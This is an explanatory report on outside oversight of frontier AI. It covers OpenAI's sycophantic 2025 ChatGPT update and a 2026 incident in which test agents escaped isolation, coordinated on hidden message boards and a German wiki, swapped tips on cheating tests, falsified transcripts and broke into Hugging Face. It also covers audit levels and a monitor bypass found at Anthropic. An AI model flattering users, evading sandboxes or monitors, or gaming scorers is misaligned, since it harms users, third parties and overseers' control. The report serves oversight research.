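- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
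- Wang says that the reason in her case was access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not released its records, which is common in personnel disputes and may protect the three as well as the company. The letter covers only what the three had been told or had heard, so it doesn't address any allegation that nobody put to them. Some facts may not be in dispute. Wang did open the message, and Korbak did talk to METR, so the disagreement is partly about whether they broke a rule and how clear the rule was.

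OpenAI had given a similar reason in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had asked three outside researchers for comments on a planning document, with the sensitive parts taken out.

The three also warn that colleagues are now afraid to speak. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they write, nobody at OpenAI can know what is allowed. The dismissals could have this effect even if the company had good grounds, because staff who don't know what the violation was have to guess how to avoid it. The strength of the effect is hard to judge, because the evidence comes from the three themselves, who no longer work there, and frightened employees are unlikely to give interviews. OpenAI told staff in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and said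 that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Those include clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would reduce the uncertainty whichever account is true.

The three describe authorised work with outsiders, and none claims to have revealed a hidden fault to the public. Whistleblower laws are poorly suited to such work. Korbak and Balesni probably did the kind of work SB 53 covers, but neither that law nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators or researchers at other companies among the people staff may safely tell.

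### What this channel misses

People who speak up can lose their jobs, their equity and their prospects in a small industry, and retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. People who have resigned have less to lose, but they no longer have access to new evidence, so their knowledge becomes outdated. The first to speak may also be those who were already most worried, which is a reason to check their interpretation against documents where possible.

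Few employees see a whole system. After Haugen testified, Facebook pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with senior executives. This was a fair reason for caution about her account of why executives acted as they did, though it did not discredit the documents. She could collect so much because Facebook let most of its staff read most of its research. The company restricted access to some internal research discussions soon afterwards. Frontier AI developers have strong reasons to be stricter, since rivals and foreign governments would like to steal their models. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI allowed staff to discuss some projects only with colleagues who had been admitted to them. Such rules protect secrets but make it less likely that any one person can connect an odd test result with an incident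 on another team.

Staff also can't disclose problems that none of them has noticed, as with the captioning system that mislabelled mosques. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is unaware of a problem or hasn't disclosed it. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other companies' websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. According to NPR, OpenAI has spent recent months reviewing what its agents did and notifying the organisations affected. Its staff may not have known about some of these intrusions when they happened.

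## Two frontier AI failures and who noticed them first

OpenAI has published dated accounts of two of its own failures, so it is possible to work out roughly when its staff learned of each and whether outsiders got there first. In April 2025 the company released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people to excess. In July 2026, agents that it was testing broke into another company's computers. (Agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software tools.)

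### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised weak ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's doubts and anger, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

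OpenAI traced the change to a stage of training in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

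The trial on real users was unlikely to catch this, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also trained the model to earn. The hospital risk score that predicted spending had the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the version OpenAI chose, which staff called HH, stood out in the trial partly because people were more likely to come back to it every day.

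The offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how much staff knew. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers were uneasy but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests, but in either case the company followed its metrics despite the concerns.

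Users immediately started complaining about the flattery, which anyone could see by asking ChatGPT an ordinary question. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from the complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days.

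### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI said the restored version, from late March, gave "more balanced responses". But chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and this version was one of them. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not introduce a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

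The harm to vulnerable users took much longer to come out. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. OpenAI did not see how widespread such conversations were, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

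Users are much less likely to expose this kind of failure than to expose bad business advice. Someone who has been convinced by a chatbot that they are a genius has little reason to complain, and may well give it a thumbs up. The evidence is also in private conversations, which reporters have to find one person at a time.

These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of its many users would have had one anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people out of 800 million, though the company has since said that such estimates "may significantly change as we learn more", as the Pulitzer Center reports. The figure includes people who were already ill, so it doesn't measure how many people were harmed. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 people would include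 about 70 with such signs, far too few to affect an average rating, which helps explain why a user trial could miss the problem.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman acknowledged ChatGPT could seriously harm a tiny share of users who were already mentally fragile. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death in April, sued OpenAI. The company then admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It has since added alerts for parents and begun searching for discussions of self-harm. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might still be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

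Outside experts found GPT-5 safer, but some users thought it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Such a target could push OpenAI towards the same mistake, although the company now has tests that might catch it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

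In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never planned to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

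The timeline combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange notes on an improvised message board and reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
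| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repairs the service, but the leaders of the response do not grasp what the message board means |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts them off, without knowing whose agents they are |
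| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public learns of it, but not of its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI does not yet suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI connects it with ExploitGym, but not with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, including stolen credentials | Both realise that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
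| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack | Everyone |

OpenAI's decisive internal alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access, six days after Hugging Face stopped the break-in and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the 19 July alert, but that alert concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, which the technical report treats as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

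OpenAI might still have discovered it without Hugging Face's disclosure. The alert did not depend on the disclosure, and the next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face might also have identified OpenAI on its own, because it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies settled the question within about a day by comparing records.

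Not every victim would have done as well. Hugging Face used AI to sort its security alerts and to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first rejected its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to run an openly available model on its own computers.

OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That seems a mild description of the alert of 27 June, when responders had already connected suspicious activity with the benchmark and the message board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that staff didn't notice the agents' collusion for weeks, but the fuller chronology published later that month shows that at least one team saw part of it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the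 company is still reviewing why its response fell short.

As with the flattering chatbot, some employees had seen signs of trouble, but outsiders exposed it because the effects had reached them. ChatGPT's users saw the flattery on their screens, and Hugging Face found an intruder in its servers. Neither needed special access to OpenAI, though Hugging Face needed good security monitoring. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message board that the agents had been using inside its systems since May.

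### METR and Redwood Research investigate

OpenAI invited two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that this was the only external investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike also worked on the incident, but as part of OpenAI's response.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They investigated seven agreed questions, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI chose the study period, 26 June to 13 July. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written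 reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also made unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

Even on these terms, the investigation found a different motive for the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the required answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained the answers honestly. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive. OpenAI's own summary, published the same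 day, gives a similar explanation, although its technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, often after reasoning that attacking was outside their assigned task.

The investigators had enough time only because OpenAI agreed to extend the planned two days to six. On the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen because the agent had used the message board. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.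 This is a sensible check for an auditor who has to accept a company's selection of data, though here both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from the company. They produced well over a thousand pages and made some serious mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data, inventing differences between two datasets, and failing to make clear that an act was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them but could not rule it out. Agents in the incident had also falsified parts of some transcripts, apparently as small tests. The main findings are probably sound because they rest on large numbers of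 messages and on excerpts that people checked, but individual anecdotes deserve less confidence.

### Why critics wanted more

The terms excluded OpenAI's earlier incidents, the later attack on its own systems, its safeguards and its handling of the incident. The investigators therefore could not check OpenAI's account of who knew what, and the dates on its side of the timeline come largely from the company itself.

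*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after the wreckage is gone, with a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison to missing wreckage is a little unfair, because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and supplied more on request. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

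David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan about a different problem, which is that groups like METR can work only if companies let them in, so they have a reason to stay on good terms. METR acknowledges in its report that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and according to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI made no redactions important to those conclusions beyond the ones noted in the text. The pressure may also affect a company's own staff, since one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had been METR's technical contact.

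The investigators nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had no obligation to invite them, but it did so while its own investigation was still under way, gave them the agents' raw reasoning and provided more data when they found the first batch inadequate. No investigation of a frontier company's internal models could have got far without that material. The exercise is a good precedent for studying how agents behave but a much weaker one for judging how a company behaves, because OpenAI set the investigation's limits.

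According to The Decoder, METR has also said that a fuller inquiry would need investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and developers to test whether the behaviour changes when they remove parts of the data.

### The gap in incident reporting

Goyal and colleagues write that the Hugging Face incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents and they broke into another company, but nobody was hurt.

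In the second incident, independent researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents in late August found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, according to Reuters. The agents had spent about two months there exchanging tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. The wiki's moderators had noticed the pages and started deleting them in June, long before anyone publicly connected them with OpenAI.

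OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, and said that it had acted in good faith and that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face. But Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack, he and Casar had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

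European rules go further than California's, but it is unclear how well they cover the wiki incident. Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI signed the EU code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly into either category.

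OpenAI said in September that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks, Gizmodo reported. A voluntary framework would help, but the company would still decide what to disclose. Meanwhile, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and many lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but usually could not tell which company was running the agents.

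## What outside evaluators of frontier AI may examine

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read its agents' reasoning but did not let them query the main model. Developers usually set the terms for outside evaluations of frontier AI, and those terms largely determine which faults evaluators can find.

### From the public product to the company's offices

An evaluator with no special permission can test only the public product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information. A fault that an evaluator finds after release may already have affected millions of people.

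Developers sometimes let evaluators test a model before release, and may switch off its safeguards to show what the model could do if those safeguards failed. This access is largely voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its then-latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

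Even a thorough test of a finished model may come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

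Evaluators learn more if they can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR tests in which access to this reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour caught from 52% to 80%. The advantage would shrink if models learned to control what they write in their reasoning, or began to reason in a form that people can't follow.

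Internal documents and interviews can reveal what the company already knows. When METR reviewed a risk report Anthropic wrote in 2025, the company shared some unredacted internal material, answered written questions and made key employees available for interviews. White-box access lets evaluators study the model's internals, but it doesn't show them whether anyone reads the alerts when the model misbehaves. An embedded assessment can cover both the model's internals and the company's practices, because evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices.

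### What each level of assurance could verify

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Several of these researchers work at groups that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could verify | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
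|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an API, plus a little internal information | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities or basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, sample logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Whether the company followed its policies in the areas sampled; whether it reported only favourable results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
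| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Whether the company hid a major training run or misrepresented its safety practices | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving its auditors, even about small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

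In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The higher levels needed further research, and the group thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss fraud. An accurate audit of one product can also give a wrong picture of the company. Even a faultless AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would have missed the research model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Sound conclusions can also soon become outdated, because connecting a model to a new tool or relaxing a filter can change what the model does.

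Failures that a company's metrics miss are a particular problem for AAL-2. At that level, auditors might conclude, for example, that they "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". Reproducing them would expose a company that had invented or selected its results, but if an evaluation measures the wrong thing, repeating it will give the same misleading answer. An auditor who repeated the original tests of Impact Pro, the hospital risk score, would have confirmed that it predicted costs well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to choose their own measures, which may matter as much as the depth of their access.

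### An experiment on access, data and computing power

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that simulated three kinds of audit. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power was available.

The researchers simulated an auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe, on examples with known answers. The probe's size, which ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters, or weights, represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the model's raw score or the probabilities of the words in its reply, and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest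 the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

The researchers trained 1,650 small models on invented data, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries and the model's answers. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (the gap runs from 0 to 1). A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs.

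This fits the experience of the Gender Shades auditors, who needed a better set of faces more than the companies' code. But a gap in average predictions doesn't show whether the predictions were right, and the experiment's resources did not include outcome records like those ProPublica used to check COMPAS.

Another task was to catch a developer who manipulates the audit. Suppose an auditor asks how a lender's model would treat a certain applicant, and the lender sends back the model's decision on a similar applicant who gets the opposite result. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small models. For each query, they found the closest input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

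A probe given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details that later layers lose, and these may not match the applicant the auditor asked about. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but enlarging the probe beyond the smallest sizes rarely did.

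These gains bring the average AUC only to about 0.69, so access made detection possible but not reliable in all cases. The developer in the experiment also provided genuine internal data for the substituted input. A developer that also faked this data would be harder to catch, though faking several layers consistently is more difficult than changing a single answer.

The last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was instructed either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The average AUCs were as follows.

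| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly better than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer might be able to give an auditor most of the benefit while keeping most of the model private. However, the pattern varied between models, and for Mistral's model, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

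The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as a model pretending not to know an answer. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, it was about 0.5 on two models. More training data often slightly worsened the results on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of one kind of deception. This is a serious limitation, since an auditor looking for deception in a new model won't know what form it will take.

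Simulated audits have other limits. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of labelled examples, which a real auditor would seldom have. In the first two tasks, the models had only five inputs each. The paper's contour charts use the best of the 64 runs, selected on the test data, which overstates an auditor's likely performance, although better-designed probes might do better still. The researchers also did not vary access to documents, logs or staff. The experiment is good evidence that different audits need different resources, but its exact figures are a poor guide to what an auditor of a frontier model should request.

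In a 2025 "auditing game" run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, teams of human auditors with different levels of access competed to find a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team restricted to an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, this comparison can't establish which made the difference. An auditor negotiating with a developer would want to know, because sharing weights and sharing training data carry different risks for the company.

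### METR's review of four companies

Outsiders have begun to examine models that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, and to the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how they used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

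METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. By late May, agents in training at OpenAI had reached the internet. This suggests that METR's warning was reasonable, although it was not quite the scenario METR had described, because OpenAI had started those agents itself.

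The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

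METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such decisions. It describes the exercise as a pilot that was not meant to provide robust accountability.

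### The case for putting evaluators inside the company

METR's first embedded assessment found faults that would have been very hard to see from outside. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring of internal agents. Charnock and colleagues write that the monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Changing a single setting altered the label and let the activity bypass the monitor. A separate bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, unmonitored.

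Testing the monitor's accuracy would not have revealed either fault, because even a monitor that catches every harmful action it receives will miss any that never reach it. METR wrote that the labelling flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should host embedded assessments now, starting with how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals developers intend. Evaluators could test safeguards on live systems, ask staff about the results and check whether fixes work. They could also examine versions of a model saved during training, because signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then disappear before release.

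Under the proposal, evaluators would be continuously present and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would control the text, and developers could redact only sensitive information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Inspectors already work on site in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Developers have legal as well as commercial reasons to hesitate. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an embedded evaluator's notes. If assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, procedures for handling court demands and clauses that let a developer withdraw before publication. A withdrawal clause might persuade a nervous company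 to take part, but it would also let the company suppress a bad result.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks.

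*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by firms new to its systems. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators can tell readers about any large cuts.

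The replies explain some of the difference between what was promised and what was done, but not all of it. A company with the right to sign off a new firm's report has a form of editorial control, even if it has a good reason for wanting that right. The information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can also overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters.

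Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Some of OpenAI's projects with outside evaluators target failures that its own measurements might miss. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will share its assessment with the public as well as the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including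 failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

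Apollo's terms also allow it to publish a finding from conversations with OpenAI staff only if it establishes the finding independently or gets a formal attestation from OpenAI. This may prevent errors when an employee misremembers something. But if these conversations are the only evidence of a failure that the company's metrics miss, OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

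### What laws and voluntary agreements require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Illinois has gone further in one respect with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A compliance audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, but it may be much less useful when the company has followed a framework that overlooks the danger.

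The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI has presented its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under it, according to Mowshowitz.

A company could keep a pledge to hire an outside auditor with a brief review through an API or with a team that stays for years. Hiring an auditor is a start, but outsiders need to know what the auditor can access, how independent it is and whether it can publish its findings to judge how far to trust a favourable report.

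### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Developers generally choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic, for example, is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, even if nobody asks it to change a finding.

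Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, observe waiting periods before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US public companies.

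Outside funding makes evaluators less dependent on developers, but they still need developers to give them access. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably doesn't need any one developer's fees. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence for the public than an audit by a group with no such ties.

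### The security case for limiting access

Developers also have good reasons to limit access. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. An attacker who obtained an evaluator's credentials could copy a model's weights, remove its safeguards or insert a hidden flaw. The evaluator METR said that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, but it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

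Working on site reduces the risk of sending sensitive material over the internet, because evaluators can use the developer's computers and secure rooms. However, people who work inside a company overhear conversations and learn how its engineers solve problems, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, restricting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must already wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

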